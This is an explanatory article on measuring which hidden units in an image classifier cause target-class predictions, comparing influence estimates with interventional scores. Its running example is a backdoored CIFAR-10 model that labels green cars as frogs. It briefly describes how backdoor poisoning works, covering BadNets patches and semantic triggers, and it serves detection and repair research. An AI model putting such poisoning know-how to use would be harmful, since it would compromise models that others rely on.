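# Influence estimates and causal interventions for finding the hidden units behind a classifier's target-class predictions

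## What does it mean for a hidden unit to be responsible for a predicted class?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and picks one class from a fixed list, such as car, frog or truck. Layers of hidden units connect the pixels to the answer. Each unit computes one number, its activation, from the numbers in the layer before it. Some units cause a given prediction, while others just happen to be active at the time. Researchers use two families of scores to tell them apart. Influence estimates are based on leaving a unit out, and interventional scores are based on setting it to a chosen value. The two overlap, because leaving a unit out amounts to setting it to zero, but they can pick out different units. This matters to anyone who wants to repair a model or check it for tampering.

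### From pixels to class scores

A typical layer multiplies the incoming activations by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a simple non-linear function to each result. A common choice is ReLU, max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. With ReLU, many units output exactly zero on any given input.

The last step is simpler, as Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, write it out. Let $h_i$ be the activation of unit $i$ in the last hidden layer, $w_{ci}$ the weight from that unit to class $c$, and $b_c$ the bias. The class score, or logit, is

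$$y_c = \sum_i w_{ci} h_i + b_c .$$

A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, $p_c = e^{y_c} / \sum_k e^{y_k}$, and the class with the highest score wins.

In this layer, a unit's contribution to a class is its weight times its activation. A unit with activation 2 and weight 1.5 adds 3 to the score, and a unit with zero activation adds nothing, however large its weight. Only differences between scores matter for the prediction, so a unit that raises "frog" and "car" by the same amount has no effect on which of them scores higher. The effect of a unit in an earlier layer can't be calculated with one multiplication, because it passes through every later layer, where other units may switch on or off in response.

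### Green cars labelled as frogs

Backdoors are a good test case because whoever planted one knows which errors the model should make. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines backdoor poisoning as an attack that makes a model misclassify inputs containing a particular pattern, the trigger. It names BadNets, from 2017, as the first such attack. BadNets added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a target class, and the classifier learned to associate the patch with that class.

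The trigger can be a natural feature of the scene instead of an added pattern. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes these semantic backdoors, using the example of a model that classifies all purple cars as birds. Nobody has to alter the image when the model is in use, because the presence of a purple car is enough to trigger the backdoor.

In *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2024) give the example used below. They relabelled the green cars as frogs in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, without changing any pixels. A standard network trained on the result classified 85% of clean inputs correctly, against 88% for the same design trained on correct labels. The first network's attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that it assigns to the target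 class, was 100%. Someone who received only that network would see a respectable accuracy and have nothing to compare it with. Sun and colleagues suggest that units capturing "green" and units capturing "wheels" jointly contribute to "frog" when they should contribute to "car".

The defender has downloaded a model from a third party. Sun and colleagues assume that the defender can read all the weights, had no part in the training, and holds a small set of clean inputs (5% of the size of the training set in their experiments). The attacker chose green cars because they are rare, so the clean set may contain none. The defender also doesn't know to look for green.

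The most obvious measurement is the trigger-activated change, the average difference between a unit's activations with and without the trigger. Iwahana and colleagues note that defenders cannot compute it, since they typically do not know the trigger. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) points out that clean data may not always be available either.

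### Three claims about one unit

Even if the defender had images of green cars, it would still be unclear what to look for in the units. A toy classifier with two classes shows why. Its last hidden layer has three units, which respond to wheels, green and frog eyes respectively. All biases are zero.

| Unit | Activation on a red car | Activation on a green car | Weight to "car" | Weight to "frog" |
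|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Green | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Frog eyes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The classifier correctly labels a red car as a car, with scores of 2 for "car" and 0 for "frog". The backdoor makes it label a green car as a frog, with scores of 2 for "car" and 3 for "frog".

The weakest claim about a unit is that it is active when the model predicts the class. This holds for the wheels unit on every green car, but its weight to "frog" is zero. A stronger claim is that changing the unit would change the class score. This holds for the frog-eyes unit, since raising it by 1 adds 3 to "frog" on any input. But it is inactive on green cars, so it doesn't contribute when the model classifies them as frogs. The third claim is that the unit causes this particular behaviour. Only the green unit qualifies, because it is active on green cars, it raises the frog score, and without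 it the model would answer "car".

A hidden unit is responsible for a target-class prediction if its activation causes that prediction, alone or together with other units. It is incidental if it is active or scores highly without doing so. The same unit can be responsible for one behaviour and incidental to another. The frog-eyes unit is responsible for real frogs being classified as frogs but incidental to the backdoor, so a defender who removed it would damage the model without disabling the backdoor.

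People easily mistake one of these claims for another. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims about network internals using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which runs from association, through the effects of interventions, to what would have happened in a particular case. The three claims above roughly correspond to its three levels. In the paper's pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported.

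The backdoor literature has a version of this problem. Sun and colleagues call a unit "guilty" if its activation stands out on triggered inputs but not on clean ones, which is a claim of the first kind. In the toy classifier, this criterion would correctly pick the green unit, but it would also pick a unit that responded to green paint and had no weight to "frog". Trigger-activated change has the same gap, at least until it is multiplied by the unit's weight to the class.

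Bleher (2026) stresses in *The Tangled Web They Weave* that one unit may help represent several features, and one feature may be spread over many units. A unit in a real network can therefore be partly responsible for both the backdoor and ordinary, correct predictions.

### Setting a unit by hand

"Brings about" is causal language, and the standard way to make it precise is a structural causal model, which lists variables and gives an equation for how each one depends on its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The gas level depends on the knob and whether the gas is connected, the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame and whether the meat is on the grill.

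Intervening on a variable means overriding its equation and leaving all the other equations unchanged. Suppose the knob is on high and someone sets the flame to low by other means. The meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays high, because the change affects only the variables that depend on the flame. Setting the flame by hand therefore gives no evidence about the knob, whereas observing a low flame that nobody had interfered with would be evidence that the knob was turned down.

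A trained network fits this scheme easily. Bleher matches the inputs to the variables set from outside, the activations to the variables computed within, and the weights, biases and non-linear functions to the equations. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) had already used the idea to measure the effect of input neurons on the output. As *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes, the intervention do($h = v$) on a hidden unit $h$ replaces the unit's function with the constant $v$, so the earlier layers no longer affect its value. The rest of the network then runs as usual, and the class score under do($h = v$) can be compared with the original score for the same image.

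Anyone with a network's weights can measure exactly how changing a hidden unit's value affects the predicted class, by overwriting that value and rerunning the rest of the network. This works because every equation is known and nothing is random once the input is fixed. In medicine, investigators have to assign a drug at random, because otherwise education or insurance might determine who takes it and distort the result. With a network, it is still difficult to decide which value to set and on which inputs.

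The toy classifier shows two difficulties. On a red car the green unit is at zero, so do(green = 0) changes nothing and the unit looks harmless. Setting it to 1 raises the "frog" score from 0 to 3 and flips the prediction, but setting the frog-eyes unit to 1 has exactly the same effect. With red cars alone, zeroing misses the responsible unit, and activating finds it along with an incidental one that no measurement of the frog score can distinguish from it. Sun and colleagues worry about the first difficulty, that responsible units may be inactive on clean inputs, but the second is just as much of a problem for a defender.

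The chosen value can also be unnatural. Bleher observes that setting activations directly to zero creates a combination of activations that no input can produce. The later layers were never trained on such combinations, so a change in the score may partly reflect how they process unfamiliar activations.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Responsibility has two parts, necessity and sufficiency, which need separate tests. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a component as necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when the component is removed, and as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. To test necessity, the experimenter removes the component and checks whether the behaviour disappears. To test sufficiency, the experimenter copies the component's activation from a run on an input that carries the relevant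 information into a run on one that does not, and checks whether the behaviour appears.

The second test is weaker than the definition of sufficiency because all the other units stay on. It shows only that a unit is sufficient given the rest of the network. In the toy classifier, copying the green unit's activation from a green car to a red one changes the prediction to "frog", even though the wheels unit still adds to the score for "car". If the wheels unit had larger weights, the same copy would not change the prediction.

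Testing for necessity has the opposite problem, because it can miss responsible units when they are redundant. If the toy classifier has a second green unit with the same weights, a green car scores 6 for "frog" and 2 for "car". Zeroing either green unit leaves "frog" ahead by 3 to 2, so neither is necessary, but zeroing both restores "car". A defender testing one unit at a time would wrongly conclude that the green units don't contribute to the "frog" prediction.

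*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) examines a simple classifier that uses a language model's activations to separate human from machine text. The study selected between 53 and 92 of 9,216 units and replaced their activations with average values. For five of the six text generators tested, accuracy fell by 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points, hardly more than for randomly chosen units, because thousands of redundant units made up for the loss. For the sixth, it fell by about one point. The study treats the result as a lower bound on how necessary the units are, partly because averaging also pushes activations into unnatural states.

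Measuring the joint effect of several units requires changing them together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) compared copying activations at one site with copying them at two sites at once in three language models. In 171 of 185 runs, the predicted interaction between the sites was over ten times more visible when both changed together. A large network has too many groups of units to test them all, so most scores cover only single units and can miss joint effects.

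Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as a claim about a specific case. They are right that an average over many inputs cannot establish such a claim, but this is less of an obstacle for a single image in a classifier, because the experimenter can rerun the same image without the unit and read the score. The experimenter still has to choose a replacement value for the unit and decide which other units to hold fixed.

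### What the answer is for

One use of identifying responsible units is to repair the network. In *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022) grant that a wrong decision could easily result from all the network's units acting together, but argue that treating them all as responsible is unlikely to help. Their method ranks the hidden units by causal effect and adjusts only the weights of the top tenth. Choosing which units to edit is called localisation. If it misses a responsible unit, the backdoor may keep working, and if it includes an incidental one, the edit may damage correct behaviour. Necessity bears most directly on whether removing a unit will work, though redundancy may make it necessary to remove a group of units.

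The other use is inspection before deployment, when the defender has to decide whether the model contains a backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists detection and repair as separate goals, and their requirements do differ. A defender inspecting a model can tolerate a few misidentified units as long as the scores for the target class differ from those for the other classes. But the scores must work on clean inputs, where the responsible units may be inactive.

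## How is the influence of a hidden unit estimated?

Influence estimation comes from statistics, where it measures how much a result depends on a single observation. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) traces it to Hampel (1974) and Cook (1977). Hampel's influence curve gives the rate at which an estimate changes when one observation receives slightly more weight. For an average, that rate is the observation's distance from the average, so an extreme value can have an unlimited effect, while its effect on a median is bounded. Cook and Weisberg used similar reasoning to find the data points that a regression depends on most, in data sets as small as 24 observations.

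The same reasoning applies to hidden units if one treats them as members of a set, as statisticians treat observations. Some weaknesses of the original method do not affect the version for hidden units, so this section describes the original first.

### Influence functions for training examples

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied influence functions to neural networks. They estimated how the loss on a test image, which measures how wrong the model's answer is, would change if a given example were left out of the training set. They approximated this change because retraining the network once per example would take far too long.

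Suppose the parameters $\hat\theta$ minimise the average loss $R$ over $n$ training examples. Give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, and the best parameters shift by some amount $\Delta$. At the new minimum the gradient is zero again:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta + \Delta) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta + \Delta) = 0 .$$

Because $\nabla R(\hat\theta) = 0$, the first term is roughly $H\Delta$, where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $R$. For small $\epsilon$ this gives $\Delta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$. Multiplying the shift per unit of weight by the gradient of the test loss gives the influence function:

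$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta) .$$

The last factor, the gradient of the loss on $z$, is the push that this example exerts on the parameters, which is small if the model already fits the example well. The inverse Hessian converts this push into a change in the parameters. The change is small where the loss curves steeply, because moving the parameters would quickly raise the loss on the other examples, and large where the loss is flat. The first factor converts the parameter change into a change in loss on the test image. Removing $z$ means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the predicted change in test loss is $-\mathcal{I}/n$.

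With $p$ parameters, building and inverting $H$ takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations, which is too many for a model with millions of parameters. Koh and Liang instead approximate only the product of $H^{-1}$ with the test gradient, which they can then reuse for every training example. They checked the result on a handwritten-digit network with 2,616 parameters. For the 100 most influential examples, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86, even though training had not converged.

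The derivation assumes a true minimum and an invertible Hessian $H$, and these assumptions hold less well in larger networks. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) points out that when a network has more parameters than it needs, $H$ has many zero or near-zero eigenvalues and therefore no inverse. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to the diagonal of $H$ and changes the estimate somewhat. *IMU* (2025) summarises an earlier study by Basu and colleagues, in which the accuracy of the estimates depended on depth, width and regularisation, and the estimates often failed to predict the effect of retraining. It adds that later work has defended the method.

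Randomness in training also complicates what is being estimated. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) stress in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that training twice on the same data gives two different models, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. Removing an example therefore changes the distribution of possible models. In one of their small regression tasks, removing a particular point shifted the average prediction only modestly but made the retrained models disagree far more with each other. They also prove that influence functions approximate the result of differentiating through a sufficiently long training run, even when the loss has more than one minimum. This may explain why the method works as well as it does in deep networks.

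*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of influence functions so far. The researchers trained GPT-2-type language models twice, once on a full body of text and once without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction or fact. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since the removed sentences were probably the source of those correct answers. Influence functions should rank the removed sentences at the top. For constructions such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences were of the right kind. The figure was at most 35% for facts and at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself", for which a simple keyword search scored 100%.

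Many of the misses were related to the prediction. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive but could still support "the boy hurt himself", and many sentences ranked highly for a fact about Paris and France mentioned only one of the two. An influence function can therefore give a high score to something that only resembles the cause.

### Leaving members out

Other influence estimates skip the calculus and remove members outright. Let $N$ be a training set with $n$ members, and let $V(S)$ be the performance of a model trained on the subset $S$. Leave-one-out is the simplest:

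$$\phi_i^{\text{LOO}} = V(N) - V(N \setminus \{i\}) .$$

If the data contain two copies of the same example, each gets a score of about zero, because the other covers for it. *Data Shapley* (2019) rejects leave-one-out because it does not satisfy the conditions for a fair division of credit, and replaces it with the Shapley value from game theory. This value averages what a member adds over all the subsets it could join. It is easiest to read in two steps. First take the average contribution of member $i$ to subsets of $k$ other members:

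$$\phi_i^{(k)} = \binom{n-1}{k}^{-1} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\},\ |S| = k} \big[ V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S) \big] .$$

Then average over all sizes:

$$\phi_i^{\text{Shapley}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \phi_i^{(k)} .$$

SubSample uses $\phi_i^{(k)}$ for one fixed $k$, and leave-one-out is the case $k = n-1$. All three scores therefore measure the same kind of contribution and differ only in how much of the set is present.

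Exact Shapley values often take exponential time to compute, since $n$ members have $2^n$ subsets (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019, *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*). SubSample comes from *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* by Feldman and Zhang (2020), who found that direct leave-one-out would take too much computation for their experiments. They instead train models on random subsets of one size, then compare the models trained with an example to those trained without it. Every model helps to score every example, so the number of models need not grow with the number of examples.

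### From examples to units

To score hidden units, let $N$ be the set of units in a trained network. $V(S)$ becomes the network's performance, or one of its class scores, when the units outside $S$ are switched off. Nobody retrains anything. For target class $c$ and $m$ inputs, leave-one-out becomes

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{x} \big[ y_c(x) - y_c(x \mid h_i = 0) \big] ,$$

the average drop in the class score under the intervention do($h_i = 0$).

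Sun and colleagues apply leave-one-out and SubSample to the units of backdoored classifiers, using clean inputs, and compare these methods with their own score. They say only that a neuron is left out, which most naturally means that its activation is set to zero. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, instead fix a unit's output at its average over a set of images, which blocks the information the unit carries but preserves the typical strength of its signal. The two choices can give different scores to a unit that is always strongly active.

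The toy classifier with two identical green units shows how the three scores differ. Its other two units respond to wheels and frog eyes. Let $V$ be 1 if the model labels a green car as a frog and 0 otherwise, counting a tie as 0.

| Other units left on | Average contribution of one green unit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0 |

Leave-one-out uses the last row and assigns the green unit an influence of zero. SubSample assigns it 2/3 or 1/3, depending on the chosen size. The Shapley value is the average of the four rows, 1/2, so the two green units receive equal credit. All three methods assign zero to the wheels and frog-eyes units.

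The three influence scores can differ only for units in earlier layers, or when $V$ is a quantity such as accuracy that does not add up across units. If $V$ is the "frog" score, all three equal the unit's contribution in the last layer, $w_{ci} h_i$, regardless of which other units are on.

Leave-one-out and SubSample on units resemble influence functions but are not influence functions, because they use no derivatives. They avoid the original method's worst problems, which are singular Hessians and random variation between training runs. Random variation doesn't arise because there is only one network, and its response to a removal is exact. However, removing a unit differs from removing a training example, because retraining without the example adjusts all the network's parameters, whereas removing a unit leaves the remaining parameters fixed.

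The full influence function can be applied to features inside a network. *Correcting Influence* (Yu, Ghosal and Gan, 2026) re-expresses one layer of a language model as a set of features, few of which are active at once, and computes influence with the inverse Hessian of the parameters after that layer. The scores show which features of a training example affected the loss on a test example, so they link a prediction to its training data, which leave-one-out on units cannot do. However, computing them requires the training examples, and a defender who downloaded a finished classifier doesn't have those.

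### Gradients

Removing units one at a time is slow, and a gradient is a cheap substitute. A forward pass runs the network from the input to the class scores. A backward pass then works from one class score back through the layers and yields its derivative with respect to every unit at once. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, average this derivative over a distribution of inputs $P$:

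$$\chi_j = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P} \left[ \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial h_j} \right] .$$

The score explains one prediction when $P$ covers a single image, and how the network recognises a class when $P$ covers all images of that class. One can also replace $y_c$ with the difference between two class scores. When Leino and colleagues did this for "sports car" and "convertible", the most influential unit responded to the top of the car.

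Leino and colleagues also tested whether average activation would work as well as influence for choosing units. For each of five classes, they kept only the selected units in one layer of an image classifier and set the others to zero. The reduced network found 71% of the chainsaws with units chosen by influence and 21% with units chosen by average activation, compared with 14% for the full network. The order was the same for the other four classes. They tuned the number of units to get the best result, so the gain over the full network is somewhat overstated, but activation was clearly the worse way to choose units.

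A plain gradient ignores whether the unit is active. In the original toy classifier, the gradient of the "frog" score is 3 for both the green unit and the frog-eyes unit, on every image. Multiplying by the activation fixes this. On a green car, activation times gradient gives 3 for the green unit and 0 for the frog-eyes unit. The product is also a straight-line estimate of leave-one-out:

$$y_c(h_j) - y_c(0) \approx h_j \, \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial h_j} .$$

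The estimate is exact in the last hidden layer but can be badly wrong in earlier layers. Suppose a unit has activation 2 and the next layer caps its effect at 1. A small change in the activation doesn't change the output, so the gradient and the estimate are both zero, yet removing the unit would lower the output from 1 to 0. The estimate can also be too high. If the next layer computes $\max(0, h - 1)$ and $h$ is 1.1, the product of activation and gradient is 1.1, but removing the unit lowers the output by only 0.1.

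Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, designed conductance to handle such cases. They fade the image in from a baseline $x'$, usually a black image, and add up the changes in the output that pass through the unit along the way:

$$\text{Cond}_j(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j} \, \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha .$$

Here $F$ is the output, $x_i$ is one pixel, and both derivatives are evaluated at the blended image $x' + \alpha(x - x')$. In the capped example, the unit's conductance is 1 because the path includes the part before the cap takes effect. The conductances of all units in a layer add up to the output for the image minus the output for the baseline.

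Dhamdhere and colleagues compared several influence scores with the actual drop in the class score after removing single filters, the channels of a convolutional layer. They used 100 images and the top ten filters for each image.

| Score | Correlation with the drop after removal |
|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 0.92 |
| Conductance | 0.79 |
| Gradient averaged along the path | 0.487 |
| Activation | 0.07 |

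They discount the first result, arguing that removing filters one by one is almost the same calculation as activation times gradient. That objection is fair if the aim is to measure importance in general, but the simpler score did better as a fast approximation to leave-one-out.

### Groups of units

A gradient at a single point cannot show that two units can compensate for each other's loss. Ghorbani and Zou address this by estimating each unit's influence with its Shapley value. They switch units off one after another in random orderings, then average the drop in performance caused by switching off each unit. To make this practical, they stop following an ordering once so many units are off that the network no longer works, and they take further samples only for units that might be among the most influential. In a network with 2,976 filters, this selective sampling cut the number of samples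 from around 100,000 to under 10,000 for most filters.

The performance measure can be accuracy on all classes or the share of one class that the network recognises. Ghorbani and Zou used overall accuracy to score 17,216 filters in Inception-v3, a standard image classifier. Switching off the ten highest-scoring filters reduced accuracy from 74% to 38%, and switching off the top twenty reduced it to 8%. Switching off twenty random filters made no difference.

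Two recent methods look for groups with gradients instead. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, score a set of units $h_1, \dots, h_N$, one from each layer, by scaling all of them from zero to their full values together:

$$\text{JAS} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} h_j \int_0^1 \sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{\partial F(\alpha h_1, \dots, \alpha h_N)}{\partial h_l} \, d\alpha .$$

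The method builds the set greedily, adding the unit in each layer that raises the score most. Oddly, the formula multiplies each activation by the gradients of all the units in the set, not just its own. The result generally differs from the change in output that switching the set off would cause, so it is better treated as a search heuristic than as a measured effect.

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) score units separately and then group them. Their standard score averages gradients over ten steps, much as conductance does, and they sum the results within each channel. A small second network then finds sets of channels that tend to contribute together across 50,000 images. Unlike activations after a ReLU, the contributions can be negative, which reveals units that are strongly active but lower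 the class score.

By default, influence estimates measure how much each hidden unit contributes to the class with the highest score. That suits a study of normal predictions, but a defender with only clean images would end up explaining why pictures of cars are classified as "car". To look for a backdoor, the defender would have to compute contributions to the suspected target class instead.

### What the scores cost

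The table gives the approximate number of passes for $n$ units and $m$ inputs, where $s$ is the number of steps along a path and $t$ is the number of random subsets or orderings.

| Score | Inputs in the average | Passes for one class |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Clean inputs in Sun and colleagues | $(n+1)m$ forward |
| SubSample | Clean inputs in Sun and colleagues | $tm$ forward |
| Exact Shapley value | Any chosen set | $2^n m$ forward |
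| Neuron Shapley, before shortcuts | Random batches of validation images | About $tnm$ forward |
| Averaged gradient | Any chosen set, such as one class | $m$ forward, $m$ backward |
| Activation times gradient | Any chosen set | $m$ forward, $m$ backward |
| Conductance | One image, or the images of a class | About $sm$ forward, $sm$ backward |
| Contributions in Melander and colleagues | 50,000 validation images | $10m$ forward, $10m$ backward |
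| Joint score in Wang and colleagues | One image at a time | About $ns$ forward, $ns$ backward per image |

The figure for conductance is based on an efficient implementation that tracks how each activation changes from one step to the next. Dhamdhere and colleagues instead computed the derivatives explicitly, and they limited their removal test to 100 images because this calculation scaled poorly.

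For a layer of 512 units and 2,500 clean images, leave-one-out takes about 1.28 million forward passes, while activation times gradient takes 2,500 forward and 2,500 backward passes. In practice the gap is often smaller, because removing a unit doesn't change the output of earlier layers, so one can store their activations and rerun only the rest of the network. For a unit in the last hidden layer, this takes only one multiplication per class.

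One forward pass produces the scores for all classes, so leave-one-out measures a unit's effect on every possible target without extra passes. A backward pass covers only one class score, so a defender who doesn't know the target class must repeat it for each candidate. With ten classes, this example requires 25,000 backward passes.

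## How is the causal effect of a hidden unit measured by intervention?

Leave-one-out always sets a unit to zero, whereas interventional analysis lets the experimenter choose the value. This helps with units that are already at zero, because leave-one-out doesn't change them. It also makes the method harder to use, since the same unit can get very different scores depending on the value chosen.

### The procedure

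The experimenter has to choose an outcome to measure, a set of inputs, a unit and a value. Sun and colleagues illustrate the remaining steps with a ten-class network. They run a clean image through it and note the activation of one unit. They add 1 to that activation, run the rest of the network and record all ten class scores. They do the same for every image in the sample, average the results, and move on to the next unit. For target class $c$ and $m$ inputs, the average change is

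$$\Delta_i(v) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_x \big[ y_c(x \mid \text{do}(h_i = v)) - y_c(x) \big] .$$

At $v = 0$ this is leave-one-out with the sign reversed.

The outcome measured depends on the fault. For a backdoor, CARE, the repair method that Sun and colleagues published in 2022, measures the target class's score. If a network treats men and women differently, the outcome is the gap between its outputs for two people who differ only in gender. If an aircraft collision-avoidance network breaks a safety rule, the outcome is the score of the manoeuvre it should choose. Scores are more sensitive than accuracy here because they also reflect changes too small to alter the predicted class.

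CARE can use clean or triggered inputs, but SODA, a 2024 backdoor detection method, must use clean ones. SODA groups the images by their true class and scores each group separately, so that an effect confined to cars isn't obscured by the other nine classes.

### Three formulas

*Neural Network Attributions* (2019) compares the expected outcome at one value with the average over all the values the unit could take:

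$$\text{ACE}(v) = \mathbb{E}[y \mid \text{do}(h = v)] - \mathbb{E}_{v'}\big[ \mathbb{E}[y \mid \text{do}(h = v')] \big] .$$

*Neural Network Attributions* treats every value between the unit's lowest and highest as equally likely, unless there is a reason to prefer some. If the outcome is the same at every value, the score is zero. The paper defines this score for inputs, which it assumes don't cause each other. Hidden units in the same layer of an ordinary feedforward network don't cause each other either, so the formula also applies to them.

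The score depends on $v$, so one can plot it as a curve. For a network that distinguishes three species of iris, the curves showed that narrow petals counted towards setosa, medium ones towards versicolor and wide ones towards virginica, which a single number per input could not show.

CARE has no baseline. Its score is the expected misbehaviour $y$ when the unit has a given value,

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid \text{do}(h = v)] ,$$

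and according to the SODA paper it requires a sample of values to estimate a unit's average effect. That average is exactly the baseline in *Neural Network Attributions*.

SODA replaces the sampled values with one that depends on the unit's own activation:

$$\big| \, \mathbb{E}[y_c] - \mathbb{E}[y_c \mid \text{do}(h = ah + b)] \, \big| , \qquad a \neq 0, \; b \neq 0 .$$

In the experiments $a = b = 1$, so the method simply adds 1 to the activation.

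The table shows how the formulas differ on the toy classifier. It gives each unit's score for "frog", assuming that activations range from 0 to 1 and that CARE averages over this range.

| Image | Unit | *Neural Network Attributions* at $v = 1$ | CARE | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red car | Wheels | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red car | Green | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Red car | Frog eyes | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Green car | Wheels | 0 | 3 | 0 |
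| Green car | Green | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Green car | Frog eyes | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3 |

All three formulas rank the units in the same order on the red car. On the green car, CARE's formula ranks the green unit last, although that unit is responsible for the frog score. The green unit is already at its maximum there, so replacing its activation with values that average 0.5 lowers the frog score from 3 to 1.5. Replacing the wheels unit's activation leaves the score at 3, because that unit has no effect on "frog". CARE repairs only the highest-scoring units, so with triggered inputs, using the formula as printed could make it miss the unit that matters most. Ranking units by the size of the change would avoid this. The problem doesn't arise with clean inputs if the unit is inactive on them.

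### Why SODA adds an offset

Silent units cause a different problem for sampling. If the green unit is at zero on every clean image, its observed range contains only zero, so every sample is zero. Sun and colleagues introduced the offset $b$ to give such a unit a non-zero value. The term $ah$ accounts for the original activation. Using one value per image also avoids sampling many.

In the last hidden layer, the effect of this intervention is easy to calculate. Replacing $h_i$ with $ah_i + b$ changes the class score by

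$$w_{ci} \big[ (a - 1) h_i + b \big] ,$$

which for $a = b = 1$ is $w_{ci}$ on every image. SODA's score is then just $|w_{ci}|$, the size of the weight from the unit to the class. One could read it from the weight matrix without running any images. The choice of images starts to matter in earlier layers, where the offset passes through other units that may switch on or off.

The absolute value hides the direction of the effect. A unit with weight $-3$ to "frog" scores the same as one with weight 3, although activating the first makes "frog" less likely. In earlier layers, effects can also cancel, because SODA averages over the images before taking the absolute value. If the offset raises the class score on half of the images and lowers it equally on the other half, the unit scores zero.

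The size of the offset is a harder problem, because adding 1 is a huge change for a unit whose activation never exceeds 0.1 and a tiny one for a unit that often reaches 50. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten changes neither the function the network computes nor the effect of zeroing the unit, but in the last hidden layer it reduces SODA's score to a tenth. Scaling the offset to each unit's typical activation would fix this for most units, but not for the silent ones, which have no typical activation on clean inputs and are the reason for using an offset.

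### Values from other inputs, averages and scaling

Activation patching means copying a value from one run of a network into another run of the same network, as in the earlier test for sufficiency. In the usual version, which *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) describes, the model answers correctly on one input and incorrectly on a slightly altered version of it. If copying an activation from the first run into the second raises the correct answer's score relative to the wrong answer's, that activation probably carries information the task requires.

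The direction in which an activation is copied determines what the test shows. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying from the successful run into the failed one, called denoising, tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying the other way, called noising, tests whether the activation is necessary to maintain it. The two methods can identify different components. In the guide's example with the words "Nobel Peace", noising identified the representations of the two words, an attention head (which moves information between words) and a neuron in the next layer. Denoising identified only the neuron, because neither the word representations nor the attention head could restore the behaviour alone.

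For a backdoor, the behaviour being studied is the wrong answer, so copying the green unit's activation from a green car to a red one is denoising, and copying it from a red car to a green one is noising. Both need images that contain the trigger, so they are more useful to a researcher who planted the backdoor than to a defender.

Scaling weakens a unit's signal without necessarily removing it. In *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues (2023) multiply a unit's outgoing weights by a factor $\beta$, where $\beta = 0$ removes the unit's influence. They test whether the average change in the class score across many images differs significantly from zero. They consider the unit necessary for the class if the score drops significantly, and a distraction if it rises significantly. They work backwards from the output, following only connections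 to units already found necessary.

Over 1,000 runs with $\beta$ between roughly 0 and 0.5, Ahmad and colleagues found that 98% to 100% of the selected units appeared every time. They conclude that the choice of value hardly matters. For the last hidden layer, this is because scaling changes the class score by $(\beta - 1) w_{ci} h_i$, so a different $\beta$ multiplies the effect on every image by the same number and leaves the significance test unchanged. The result is more informative for earlier layers, but it doesn't extend to offsets. Scaling leaves a silent unit's activation at zero, so it can't show what the unit would do if it were active.

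| Value given to the unit | Question | What it tests | Can it reveal a unit that is silent on clean inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Does the prediction depend on this activation? | Necessity | Only with triggered inputs |
| Average over many inputs | Does it depend on how the activation varies between inputs? | Necessity | Only with triggered inputs |
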